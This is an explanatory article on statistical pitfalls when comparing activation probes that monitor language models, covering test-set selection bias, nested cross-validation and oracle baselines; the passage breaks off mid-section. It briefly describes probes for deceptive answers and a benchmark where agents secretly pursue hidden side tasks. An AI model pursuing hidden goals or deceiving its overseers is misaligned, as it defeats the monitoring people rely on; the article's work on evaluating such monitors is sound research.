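# Fair comparison of probing methods: how choosing baselines and settings on test data changes the claimed gain

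## What a probe comparison involves

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, usually a large language model, while the network itself stays fixed. The probe outputs a score for some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether an answer is deceptive or whether a request is about breaking into computers. To show that a new kind of probe beats existing ones, researchers usually present a table of test scores in which it scores higher than its baselines (the existing or simpler methods it is compared with). The size of that margin depends on how good the methods are, but also on how the researchers chose each method's settings and which data they looked at while choosing.

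Probes began as a tool for analysing networks and are now also used to monitor them with little extra computation. As Khatri points out in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the model computes its activations anyway, so only the classifier has to be added. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model classifiers with roughly a millionth of the computation. The AI developer Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Google DeepMind already runs misuse probes in the public version of its Gemini models, drawing on work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A newer reason to use probes, which Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team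 priorities update* (2026), is that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down, so text-based monitors have less evidence to use.

### Activations and a worked example

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, called its activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token conversation yields 32 tables, each with 50 rows and 4,096 columns. A simple probe uses only one of these tables.

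Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception probe on this model. They put each of 306 true facts into two conversations that differ only in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top, which describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. In both, the assistant begins to state the fact and stops five words short of the end ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), so the sentence could still finish as a truth or a lie. The probe gets activations only from this unfinished sentence, because the system prompt contains the label in plain words and a probe with access to it would have nothing to detect.

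The classifier is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation vector *x*, plus a constant *b*, and it computes

p = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where *p* is the estimated probability that the conversation is a deceptive one. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that give high probability to the correct labels. It also adds a penalty λ‖w‖² for large weights, known as L2 regularisation. The penalty is no mere refinement here. Bajwa and Poesio trained on four fifths of their facts, or about 490 conversations, and with 4,096 weights an unpenalised logistic regression on one vector per conversation can fit practically any labelling of 490 examples, including a random one.

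### Scoring a probe with AUROC

The usual measure of success is AUROC (AUC in some papers), the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive–honest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC can compare methods that produce scores on different scales.

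AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working monitor needs a specific one. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, yet at a threshold that raises false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%.

Differences between good methods tend to be small. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with language models that monitor an AI agent by reading its actions. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark where some agents pursue a hidden side task, their strongest probe reached 98.7% AUROC and their strongest text monitor reached 97.7%. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The one-point gain on SHADE-Arena is worth having because it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2.3% to 1.3%. But a developer may choose one monitor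 over another because of a one-point lead, and small changes to the comparison can produce or erase a lead of that size.

### How one probe becomes 1,280

Training a logistic-regression probe requires choosing a layer, and there is no safe default. In the same 32-layer model, Bajwa and Poesio detected deception best at layer 12, sycophancy at layer 19 and high-stakes situations at layer 20.

Token pooling is the rule for turning many token vectors into one score. McKenzie and colleagues tried six rules. The three simplest use the last token, the mean over all tokens, and the highest-scoring token. A fourth takes the highest average within a sliding window. The other two are weighted averages, with weights that come from the token scores (softmax pooling) or from a second learned vector (attention pooling). The choice of rule can affect results greatly. When Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception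 probes on conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression scored 0.722 with mean pooling and 0.571 with the last token, at the same layer and with the same penalty.

The strength of the regularisation is a third choice. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also has settings to choose, such as the step size and the number of passes over the data. For probes with more structure than a logistic regression, the random seed that sets the starting weights is another choice. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss (weighted error on data kept out of training). This reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, though the typical reduction was only 0.003. Switching from a plain linear probe to the best design reduced the test loss by 0.039.

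One full set of such choices is a configuration, and the choices multiply. A quite ordinary search over 32 layers, 4 poolings and 10 regularisation strengths gives

32 × 4 × 10 = 1,280 candidates,

and three seeds for each would make it 3,840. Real searches have this shape. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, searched over layers, four poolings and three penalty settings to find probes for insecure code in five models. The winning layer ranged from 7 to 21. The winning penalty setting was the same for all five and sat at the edge of the grid, a hint that a wider grid might have held something better still. Khatri, studying numerical stability and not hunting for a winner, trained 864 probes, which comes to 144 for each pairing of model and dataset.

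Once the activations are on disk, a probe trains quickly, so the experimenter can largely choose how many configurations to try for each method (its search budget). This budget can differ between the new probe and the baseline.

### Training, validation and test data

The standard way to choose among the 1,280 candidates is to split the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. Researchers fit each candidate's weights on the training set, score each candidate on the validation set, which is kept out of training, and keep the configuration that scores best. Once every choice is final, they run the selected probe on the test set once and report that score.

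Whether a set is a validation set or a test set depends on how the experimenters use it, not what they call it. If they use test scores to choose a layer, they have used their test set as a validation set and no longer have a test set.

McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling methods on development data, their name for validation data, and attention pooling performed best. On the test data, softmax pooling was slightly better. They noted this but correctly stayed with attention pooling. Switching would have raised the reported score somewhat, but only by using the test labels to choose the method.

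Closely related examples also have to stay in the same set. Two copies of the same function, or the honest and deceptive versions of the same fact, are hardly independent, so a probe trained on one has an unfair advantage on the other. Wiryadi therefore kept each software project on one side of every split.

### Cross-validation, plain and nested

Labelled data are often too scarce for a separate validation set of useful size. In k-fold cross-validation, every training example takes a turn as validation data. With k = 5 and the grid above, it goes like this:

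1. Divide the training data at random into five equal parts, or folds.
2. Put the first fold aside, train all 1,280 configurations on the other four, and score each on the first.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds put aside in turn.
4. Average the five scores of each configuration and pick the configuration with the highest average.
5. Retrain that configuration on all five folds together.

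This takes 6,401 rounds of training. A different random division can produce a different winner, so *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) recommends repeating the whole procedure with new divisions and averaging the results. The study used 50 divisions.

It is tempting to report the winner's average from step 4 as its performance. Krstajic and colleagues list this among the pitfalls and credit the statistician Stone with first separating the two tasks involved, choosing a model and assessing it. The winner has the highest of 1,280 averages, and some of that height may be luck. Wiryadi gives both numbers for each chosen probe, the cross-validated AUROC that won it the place and its AUROC on 152 functions from projects outside the search:

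| Model | Layer | Pooling | Cross-validated | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | max | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | sliding-window max | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 7 | max | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Devstral-Small | 21 | max | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | max | 0.846 | 0.787 |

The held-out column varies more across probes than the cross-validated column, which is nearly flat. Two probes score six or seven points lower on held-out data than in cross-validation. With only 152 functions, each held-out figure has a standard error of roughly three points, so these drops do not prove much about selection, but they do show that the cross-validated figure can be a poor predictor of a particular probe's held-out performance.

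Nested cross-validation can choose a configuration and score it fairly using the same limited data. Varma and Simon (2006) argue in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that picking the configuration with the best validation score is a kind of training, so it should be part of the procedure being tested. Di Cicco (2026) used this method in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* to test a probe that predicts, before a model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. The study used 444 programming tasks and compared 40 configurations, combining eight layers with five regularisation strengths.

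1. Put a random fifth of the tasks aside. This is the outer test set.
2. On the other four fifths, run ordinary 5-fold cross-validation over the 40 configurations and pick the best. This is the inner loop.
3. Retrain the winner on the whole four fifths.
4. Score it once on the outer test set.
5. Start again with a new random fifth, 50 times in all, and average the 50 scores.

In textbook nested cross-validation, the outer test sets are folds that together cover the data exactly once, but Di Cicco drew a new random test set in each of the 50 rounds. The result was an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008. This measures the procedure of searching 40 configurations and training the winner, not a single probe, because the inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 rounds, layer 29 in 13, and every other candidate layer at least twice. The ± 0.008 reflects variation between the random splits and leaves out the uncertainty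 that comes from having only 444 tasks.

The effect of nesting depends on the case. *Nested versus non-nested cross-validation*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, searches only six configurations on a small, easy dataset. On average, the score used to select the best configuration is 0.0076 higher than the nested score. A probe search over 1,280 configurations is much larger, and a one-point margin (0.01) is not much more than 0.0076.

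### The claimed gain

All of this applies to each side of a comparison separately. The claimed gain is a subtraction:

claimed gain = test score of the new method − test score of the baseline.

Each of the two scores comes from a configuration that someone chose using some data. A method is validation-selected if its configuration was chosen on validation data, including by cross-validation, and test-selected if its configuration is the one that scored best on the same test set used for the reported score. Test selection rarely looks like cheating. For example, an experimenter may plot test AUROC for all 32 layers and report the peak, or may have no validation data for a baseline and report its best test score to avoid underrating it.

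The two sides of a comparison may be configured differently. Wiryadi compared the code-security probes with a baseline that simply asked the same model whether the code was vulnerable. The probe's configuration came from cross-validation on the training data. For the baseline, Wiryadi used whichever combination of three prompts and two ways of extracting the answer did best on the test vulnerabilities. The probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version more often than this baseline did, by 3 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. Would the gain have been larger or smaller if the baseline had also been selected on validation data? And would the gain rise or fall if test scores were instead used to choose the new probe's configuration from its 1,280 candidates?

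## What probability theory predicts about the direction and size of the bias

Either change could only have raised Wiryadi's gain or left it where it was. The highest number in a list is at least as high as any other number in the list. A baseline picked on validation data therefore cannot beat the best of the same six combinations on the test set, and a probe picked on the test set cannot score below the one that cross-validation picked from the same candidates. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, use this difference as their measure of overfitting. It is the selection gap:

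selection gap = max over k of T(k) − T(v),

where T(k) is the test score of configuration k and v is the configuration with the best validation score. The gap is zero if the validation winner also tops the test scores, and positive otherwise. This is true in every single run, not just on average.

The direction of the bias follows from arithmetic, but its size depends on how noisy the test scores are, how many configurations each side tried, and how much those configurations differ in true performance.

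### Why the best of K scores is too high

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, consider ten classifiers that answer 100 yes/no questions by guessing at random. Each has a true accuracy of 0.5, but the best of the ten scores 0.575 on average. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 0.575. Yauney and Mimno then tried up to 200 prompts per task on six small language models and kept the best prompt's score. Of the 255 results that beat ordinary chance, 56 did not beat the best of equally many random guessers.

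For a probe, write the test score of configuration k as

T(k) = μ(k) + ε(k).

Here μ(k) is the true score, which configuration k would get on unlimited test examples, and ε(k) is the error due to the particular test sample. If the experimenter fixes the configuration in advance, ε(k) averages zero and the test score is an unbiased estimate of μ(k). If the experimenter instead picks the configuration with the highest test score, that score tends to be too high, because a positive ε(k) makes a configuration more likely to win. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) defines the resulting bias as the average of T(w) − μ(w), where w is the winning configuration. We call this average the method's optimism.

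The usual reference for this effect in machine learning is *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010), which called it selection bias and found it in evaluation protocols that many researchers were using at the time. It is also called the winner's curse. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, states a closely related inequality, that the expected maximum of several noisy scores is at least as large as the largest expected score. This holds because the maximum in every run is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate. A test-selected score therefore overestimates, on average, even the best true score in the grid.

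Suppose K configurations have the same true score, and their noise is normal with standard deviation τ. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) derives a bound on the overshoot from the moment-generating function, the average of exp(sε), where ε is one noise term. Let M be the largest of the K noise terms and s any positive number.

1. exp(sM) equals one of the K terms exp(sε(k)). All of them are positive, so exp(sM) is no larger than their sum.
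2. For normal noise, each term averages exp(s²τ²/2). The average of exp(sM) is therefore at most K · exp(s²τ²/2).
3. The exponential curves upwards, so exp(s · E[M]) is at most the average of exp(sM) (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives E[M] ≤ (ln K)/s + sτ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 ln K)/τ, and there it equals τ√(2 ln K).

The result is

E[M] ≤ τ√(2 ln K).

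No step assumes that the candidates are independent, which matters for probes, because neighbouring layers and neighbouring penalties give very similar classifiers.

The bound is on the high side even when the noise is independent. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, put the exact expected maximum of 50 standard normals at 2.25, where the formula gives 2.80. For 500 it is 3.04 against 3.53. They recommend that people stop using √(2 ln K) as an approximation unless K is enormous. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an old approximation by the statistician Blom instead, Φ⁻¹((K − α)/(K − 2α + 1)), where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a standard normal value. They set the constant α to 0.5 to be on the safe side, which gives 2.15 for 32 candidates, slightly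 above the exact 2.07. For the search sizes that come up in this section, the exact values are roughly these, in units of τ:

| Configurations tried | Expected maximum | Bound √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| 320 | 2.90 | 3.40 |
| 1,280 | 3.31 | 3.78 |

The optimism grows slowly with the number of configurations. Going from 32 configurations to 320 raises it by about 40%, while cutting the test set to a quarter of its size doubles it, because τ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test examples. A researcher worried about test selection should therefore check the size of the test set before the size of the grid.

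This assumes that the candidates are equally good, which is the worst case. Take two configurations whose true scores differ by δ, with independent noise of standard deviation τ on each. On average, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by τ√2 · φ(δ/(τ√2)), where φ is the standard normal density. At δ = 0 this bias is 0.56τ, as in the table. It falls to 0.21τ if one configuration is better by 2τ, and to about 0.01τ at 4τ, because noise then rarely changes which configuration wins. McLatchie and Vehtari likewise note that in larger pools the bias is negligible when one model is clearly ahead and grows with the number of near-equals. In a sweep over 32 layers where only five come near the peak, the relevant K is closer to 5 than to 32.

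### How the bias passes into the gain

The claimed gain is one score minus another, so on average

claimed gain = true gain + optimism of the new method − optimism of the baseline.

Choosing a method's configuration on validation data avoids this optimistic bias, because the test data play no part in the choice. The test score is still noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose the new probe has a true score of 0.90 and the baseline 0.88. Each has 32 equally good configurations, and each configuration's test score carries independent noise of 0.01. Test selection then adds 2.07 × 0.01, or about 0.021, to whichever side gets it. The true gain is +0.020, and the expected claimed gains are:

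| | Baseline validation-selected | Baseline test-selected |
|---|---|---|
| New method validation-selected | +0.020 | −0.001 |
| New method test-selected | +0.041 | +0.020 |

The average measured gain from a real two-point improvement can thus vanish or double, even with the same probes. In a single experiment with both sides selected on validation data, the measured gain would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a result of +0.006 or +0.034 would not be unusual.

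In the bottom-right cell, the gain is correct even though both scores are about two points too high. The report would give 0.921 for the new probe and 0.901 for the baseline, so a developer who expected 0.921 in use would get about 0.90. The errors cancel in the subtraction because the probe and the baseline have the same noise, the same number of configurations and the same spread of quality among them.

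A new method is often tuned over more configurations than its baseline, so the biases in their scores don't fully cancel. If we choose the best of 320 configurations for the new probe and the best of 32 for the baseline, both on test data, selection inflates the new probe's score by 0.029 and the baseline's by 0.021. This raises the measured gain by 0.008, to about +0.028. The ranking of the two methods is more easily distorted than the gain. If all 352 configurations had the same true score and independent noise, the new method would have the highest score 91% of the time (320/352).

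In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe a case of unequal searches that they found when auditing results from their own AutoML system (software that tries out many models and settings automatically). In one early check, the best test score from the system's search beat the best test score from its fixed pool of standard models on 87.8% of 1,635 datasets. But the search had a median of 48 candidates to choose from, while the pool held at most 12 models. If all 60 had been equally good, the search would have won about 80% of the time by luck. Zhang and Zhao also note that more computing time allows a search to try more candidates, so a method that selects on test data will seem to improve with computing time more than it really does.

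Equal search budgets do not guarantee equal optimism either. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers (kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and a Gaussian process) on thirteen benchmark datasets, each with many splits into training and test data. When they tuned every classifier separately on each split, the average ranks were almost level, at 1.92, 2.08 and 2.00. They then tried a popular shortcut: tuning on the first five splits only and applying the median settings to all the others, so that some of the data used in tuning are later used as test data. When they used the shortcut for ridge regression alone, its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others. This lead was statistically significant but entirely spurious. When they used the shortcut for all three, ridge regression still came out ahead, at 1.54 against 2.23, because the shortcut biased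 its results more. On a heart-disease dataset, for example, the shortcut lowered the error rate of ridge regression by 1.01 percentage points and that of the Gaussian process by 0.27.

The shortcut combines test selection with a second effect, because a median of five settings is steadier than any one of them. In a simulation with no reuse of test data, the shortcut still gave overly optimistic results. With probes too, the same protocol can favour one method more than another. Cawley and Talbot found that the methods whose tuning is least reliable benefit most, so a probe with many sensitive settings would gain more from test selection than a plain logistic regression.

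### Noise that all candidates share

τ is smaller than the standard error of a single test score because, as Zhang and Zhao explain, all the candidates are tested on the same examples. For a probe with accuracy 0.9 on 500 test examples, that standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 0.013.

If the test set happens to contain many easy examples, every candidate's score goes up. We can write the noise as ε(k) = c + e(k), where c is shared by all candidates and e(k) is specific to candidate k. The highest score is raised by c plus the largest e(k). Since c averages zero and doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, the upward bias comes only from the e(k).

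The size of the individual part follows from how often the candidates disagree. Suppose two equally accurate probes give different yes/no answers on 4% of examples.

1. On 96% of the examples both are right or both are wrong, and the difference between them is zero. On the other 4% exactly one is right, so the difference is +1 or −1.
2. The variance of this difference is 0.04 for one example. For the average over 500 examples it is 0.04/500, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0089.
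3. Two individual noise terms of equal size went into that difference. Dividing by √2 gives about 0.0063 for each.

The relevant noise is therefore about 0.006, not 0.013. With 32 equally good candidates, selecting on test data would add 0.013 to the score, rather than the 0.028 that the naive calculation predicts. In the two-by-two table, a noise of 0.0063 would raise the top-right cell from −0.001 to +0.007, so the oracle baseline would hide most of the improvement instead of all of it.

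Probes trained on the same activations with slightly different penalties may disagree on far fewer than 4% of examples, which makes their scores almost perfectly correlated. For this reason, a grid of 1,280 configurations can behave like a much smaller one. In Zhang and Zhao's experiment, the bound with the naive standard error was about five times larger than the bias they measured. They still recommend it as a quick screen because it requires only the size of the test set and the number of candidates. A margin above the bound is hard to attribute to selection, but the bound can't settle whether selection explains a smaller margin.

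The same reasoning applies to AUROC, although it has no equally simple formula because each example belongs to many pairs. An experimenter can draw new test sets at random from the existing one, recompute every candidate's AUROC on each, and measure how much the differences between candidates vary. The variation of a single candidate's AUROC would again be too large to use.

Shared noise can also make the difference between two methods on one test set considerably more precise than either score. If the new probe and the baseline get the same hard examples wrong, that part of the noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

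### Luck on the test sample and a truly worse choice

It would be wrong to read the whole selection gap as luck. Validation data are finite too, and they sometimes point to a configuration that really is worse than the best one available. Write μ* for the best true score in the grid. On average,

selection gap = (best test score − μ*) + (μ* − true score of the validation-selected configuration).

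The first bracket is luck on the test sample, which a larger test set would reduce. The second is the loss from making a truly worse choice, which a larger validation set would reduce. Neither can be negative on average. McLatchie and Vehtari draw nearly the same distinction between selection-induced bias and over-fitting in selection, but they measure the luck from the winner's own true score rather than from the best true score in the pool.

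In the example with 32 equally good configurations, the gap of 0.021 is all luck, because every choice has the same true score. Suppose instead that a baseline has two configurations with true scores of 0.90 and 0.88, and that the noise on each score is 0.02 on a small validation set and 0.01 on the test set. Choosing by validation score gives the worse configuration 24% of the time, which lowers the average true score by 0.24 × 0.02, or 0.0048. The better of the two test scores averages 0.9005, which is 0.0005 above the best true score because of luck. The total gap is 0.0053, and nine tenths of it is a real loss from sometimes choosing the worse configuration.

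Both patterns occur in experiments. McLatchie and Vehtari simulated datasets of 100 points and used cross-validation to choose among up to 100 small regression models. The chosen model's score became more inflated as the number of models grew, but the model itself was hardly worse than the best one, because most of the candidates were about equally good.

Cawley and Talbot found the opposite when they compared two versions of kernel ridge regression, one with a single scale setting for all input features and one with a separate scale for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On the heart-disease data, with 170 training examples and 13 features, the second version scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a much higher test error rate (22.8% against 16.7%). The extra settings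 had made it easier for tuning to fit chance patterns in the sample. A probe with learned pooling, several penalties and a choice of layer runs the same risk on a few hundred labelled examples.

Whether a baseline should be penalized for a truly worse choice of settings depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a developer wants to know which probe will work better after tuning on the labels at hand, difficulty of tuning is a real defect, and the validation-selected score is the relevant one. Cawley and Talbot take this view and argue that researchers should compare combinations of a learning algorithm and a selection procedure, since neither is ever used alone. But if the claim is that the new probe reads out something no logistic regression could find in the same activations, choosing a bad layer for the logistic regression provides no evidence for it. The relevant quantity for that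 claim is μ*. On average, the validation-selected score underestimates μ* and the test-selected score overestimates it. In the example with two configurations, the excess was tiny, and the test-selected score was a much better estimate.

The formula assumes that validation and test examples come from the same source. When they do not, the second bracket can become much larger, because the configuration that scores best on even a huge validation set may not be the best one for the test data.

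### When an oracle baseline is conservative

Researchers who give the baseline its best test score often call the comparison conservative. This is correct for the claim "our probe is better". The known bias favors the baseline, so any remaining gain is, on average, an underestimate. In Wiryadi's comparison, the baseline got the best of six combinations, which raises its expected score by at most about 1.27 standard deviations of noise, and the probes still beat it.

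The same comparison is not conservative if the paper concludes that the new method adds nothing. In the top-right cell of the two-by-two table, a probe that is truly two points better appears slightly worse than its baseline, with a difference of −0.001. If a paper reported this difference as evidence against the new probe, its conclusion would result from how it chose the baseline's configuration. Describing the baseline as "generously tuned" would make the negative result sound more careful, even though that tuning produced it. A conservative test of a negative claim selects the new method's configuration on test data and the baseline's on validation data, then checks whether a gain appears even then.

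On any one test set, the gain with both methods selected on validation data must lie between the gains from the two lopsided comparisons, where only the baseline or only the new method is selected on test data. In the example, this range is wide, from −0.001 to +0.041. If both ends have the same sign, the choice of selection rule cannot have determined which method came out ahead.

Zhang and Zhao make a mistake of this kind in their audit. To measure how much their system had gained from selection on test data, they took a maximum over slightly fewer candidates than the original search had used. They called the resulting figure conservative, which is true for the claim that test selection inflates results. But they also concluded that unequal computing time caused most of the distortion and test selection caused rather little. Underestimating the effect of test selection makes that second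 conclusion easier to reach.

Even a positive claim is not always conservative when the baseline's settings are chosen on test data. The baseline's grid has to contain good settings, because test selection can only find the best of what is there. A baseline that had only the last layer to choose from would remain weak, and its weakness could easily outweigh a point or two of optimism. The new method's designers must also not have used the test data. If they looked at test scores while deciding on the pooling rule, both methods' scores are somewhat optimistic, and nobody can tell from the final table which is more so. Finally, the bias runs against the claim only on average. One test sample can happen to suit the new probe, so the gain still needs a confidence interval.

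An oracle baseline also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Fregonara and colleagues point out that researchers who tune on validation data may have to compare their results with published scores that were tuned on the test set. A newcomer's better method can then look worse, which makes it hard to publish. In a field where this happens, comparing new methods with oracle baselines protects readers from false improvements but will also keep some real ones from them.

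### Choosing the comparison itself by its result

Choosing which baseline or layer to report can also introduce selection bias. Suppose a paper has five baselines, all with a true score of 0.88, and reports the gain over the weakest in its abstract. The expected minimum of five standard normals is −1.16, so the weakest baseline scores about 0.868 and a true gain of +0.020 appears as +0.032. If the baselines differ in true quality, the inflation is larger, and adding test data does not remove it.

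When a figure plots both methods at every layer, readers tend to focus on the layer with the largest gap, which is another way of selecting on test data. The difference at each layer includes noise from both methods. If each method has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.014. The largest of 32 such differences exceeds the true gain by about 2.07 × 0.014, or 0.029. This bias is larger than the bias from selecting only the new method on test data, because the largest gap tends to occur where noise raises the new method's score and lowers the baseline's. Two identical methods would show a gain of nearly three points at the selected layer.

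Some comparisons instead use the same layer for both methods, so that only the probe differs. The result then depends on which method the layer was chosen for. The table below keeps the assumptions of the two-by-two example (true gain +0.020 everywhere, independent noise of 0.01, 32 layers) and adds the two choices among five baselines.

| What the experimenter reports | Expected claimed gain |
|---|---|
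| Gain over the weakest of five equal baselines | +0.032 |
| Gain over the strongest of five equal baselines | +0.008 |
| The layer with the largest difference | +0.049 |
| The new method's best test layer, for both methods | +0.041 |
| The baseline's best test layer, for both methods | −0.001 |

When both methods are compared at the baseline's best test layer, the baseline's score includes all the luck of that selection, while the new method's score is an ordinary draw. This lowers the measured gain as an oracle baseline does, with two differences. Both probes read the same activations, so some of the luck at that layer will probably raise the new method's score too, and the gain will then fall less. The two methods may also truly peak at different layers, which puts the new method at a disadvantage. Suppose the baseline does best at layer 14, with 0.88, and the new probe reaches 0.90 at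 layer 20 but only 0.87 at layer 14. The new probe then scores below the baseline when both are compared at layer 14. Choosing layer 14 on validation data would remove the luck but not this disadvantage.

Comparing probes on a shared layer is a reasonable way to find out which works better on that layer. It is little help in deciding which method a developer should use, since the developer could choose a separate layer for each method.

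### The best fixed configuration and the per-example oracle

So far, the oracle has picked one configuration for the whole test set. Some papers also use "oracle" for a much stronger method that behaves very differently because it picks the best candidate separately for each example.

The ten random guessers illustrate the difference. On 100 yes/no questions, the best single guesser scored 57.5%. A per-example oracle, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten got it right, scores 99.9%, because all ten are wrong on average only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 questions. With more test data, the best single guesser's accuracy falls back towards 50%, but the oracle's stays at 99.9%.

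Rahman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Headroom Without Signal*, ran into this problem while estimating heart rates from thermal video of faces. They had 168 candidate methods, combining different face regions, filters and estimators, and 6,816 ten-second windows of video. The best fixed candidate had an average error of 10.74 beats per minute, worse than the 8.61 from always answering 74.6. The per-example oracle had an average error of only 0.91. Researchers commonly read the difference between the best fixed candidate and the oracle as headroom, meaning accuracy that could still be gained by choosing better among the candidates.

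But a low oracle error does not require any information about the heart. If K guesses fall at random between a and b, the closest of them misses the truth by about

(b − a) / (2(K + 1))

on average. With 168 guesses between 45 and 180 beats per minute, this comes to 0.40. The error falls roughly as 1/K with no signal whatever. In Rahman and colleagues' data it fell from 27.38 with one candidate to 4.65 with ten and 2.82 with twenty, close to the curve for random guesses.

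They then checked this directly by running 24 processing settings on the forehead signal and scoring the per-example oracle, which had an error of 4.61 beats per minute. The error was 4.62 when they substituted a forehead signal from a different recording. The substitute usually came from the same person under another condition, so it may have preserved that person's typical heart rate, and the check did not cover the full set of 168 candidates. Still, the oracle did about as well on the wrong recording, so its score on the right one gives no reason to think that recording contains a usable pulse.

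For probes, a per-example oracle over layers would be a very misleading baseline. It would beat almost any new method, and the reader could not tell whether it did so because the layers held complementary information or because it had 32 chances to get each example right. By contrast, someone could deploy the best fixed configuration, even if its test score is a little too high.

Picking the best configuration separately for each test dataset can bias the result more than picking one configuration for all of them. Suppose an experimenter compares 32 equally good configurations on a benchmark of eight datasets with 500 examples each, and each configuration has an individual noise of 0.0063 per dataset. If the experimenter picks one configuration by its average over all eight datasets, the noise of that average is 0.0063/√8, and the optimism is about 0.005. If they pick a separate winner on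 each dataset, the optimism rises to 0.013. Both cases use the same number of configurations and the same amount of test data, but the second involves eight choices, each made on an eighth of the data.

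## Experiments that tune on the test set deliberately

Several groups have deliberately selected on test data to measure the effect on results. The simplest design uses data with no signal, so any apparent success must come from the procedure. Varma and Simon used this design with synthetic gene measurements in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. Each dataset had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

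They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation on at least 1,000 such datasets and recorded the cross-validated error of the best setting. This error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which assign a sample to the nearest class average, and 41.7% for a support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest margin. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low. The bias was this large because an error rate measured on 40 samples has a standard error of about eight points.

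Nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias and gave an estimated error of 54.2% for shrunken centroids, slightly above the true 50%. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but an extra sample can't help when the data contain no signal. A more likely cause is that removing one sample leaves 19 from its class and 20 from the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class.

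### Making a useless method look good

*Over-optimism in bioinformatics* (Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues, 2010) examines how bias affects a comparison between classifiers, rather than the score of a single one. The researchers had developed a classifier that predicted disease using knowledge of which genes work together. The extra knowledge didn't improve its predictions. They then set out to present the classifier as favourably as they could.

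On each of four patient datasets, the researchers picked the best of 12 ways of preselecting genes, and then the best of 11 versions of the new method. The chosen version had lower error than five existing methods in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Three of the five existing methods were run with the gene preselection that worked best for the new method, which is much like comparing two probes at the new probe's best layer.

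The claimed gain depended heavily on the choice of baseline. On the smallest dataset, with 22 patients, a paper could have reported a gain of 26.9 percentage points over a support vector machine, or only 1.7 over a simpler version of the same method without the gene knowledge.

The advantage faded when Jelizarow and colleagues applied the choices made on one dataset to another. On the 22-patient dataset, the error was 12.9% with the version and preselection chosen on that dataset, but 18.0%, 22.1% and 27.4% with those chosen on the other three. Some of this increase may come from real differences between the datasets rather than luck, since different datasets can need different settings, just as different language models need different probe layers. Still, the four results together would not justify recommending the method.

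Cross-validation can account for the choice among the 12 preselections. Accounting for the 11 versions is harder, because researchers usually try such variants one after another over months and may forget some. Jelizarow and colleagues therefore want new methods tested on datasets that weren't used to develop them.

### 36,000 models selected both ways

Fregonara and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on the question. They measured the selection gap many times over and checked what happens to a ranking when one model is test-selected and when all of them are. A single run went like this:

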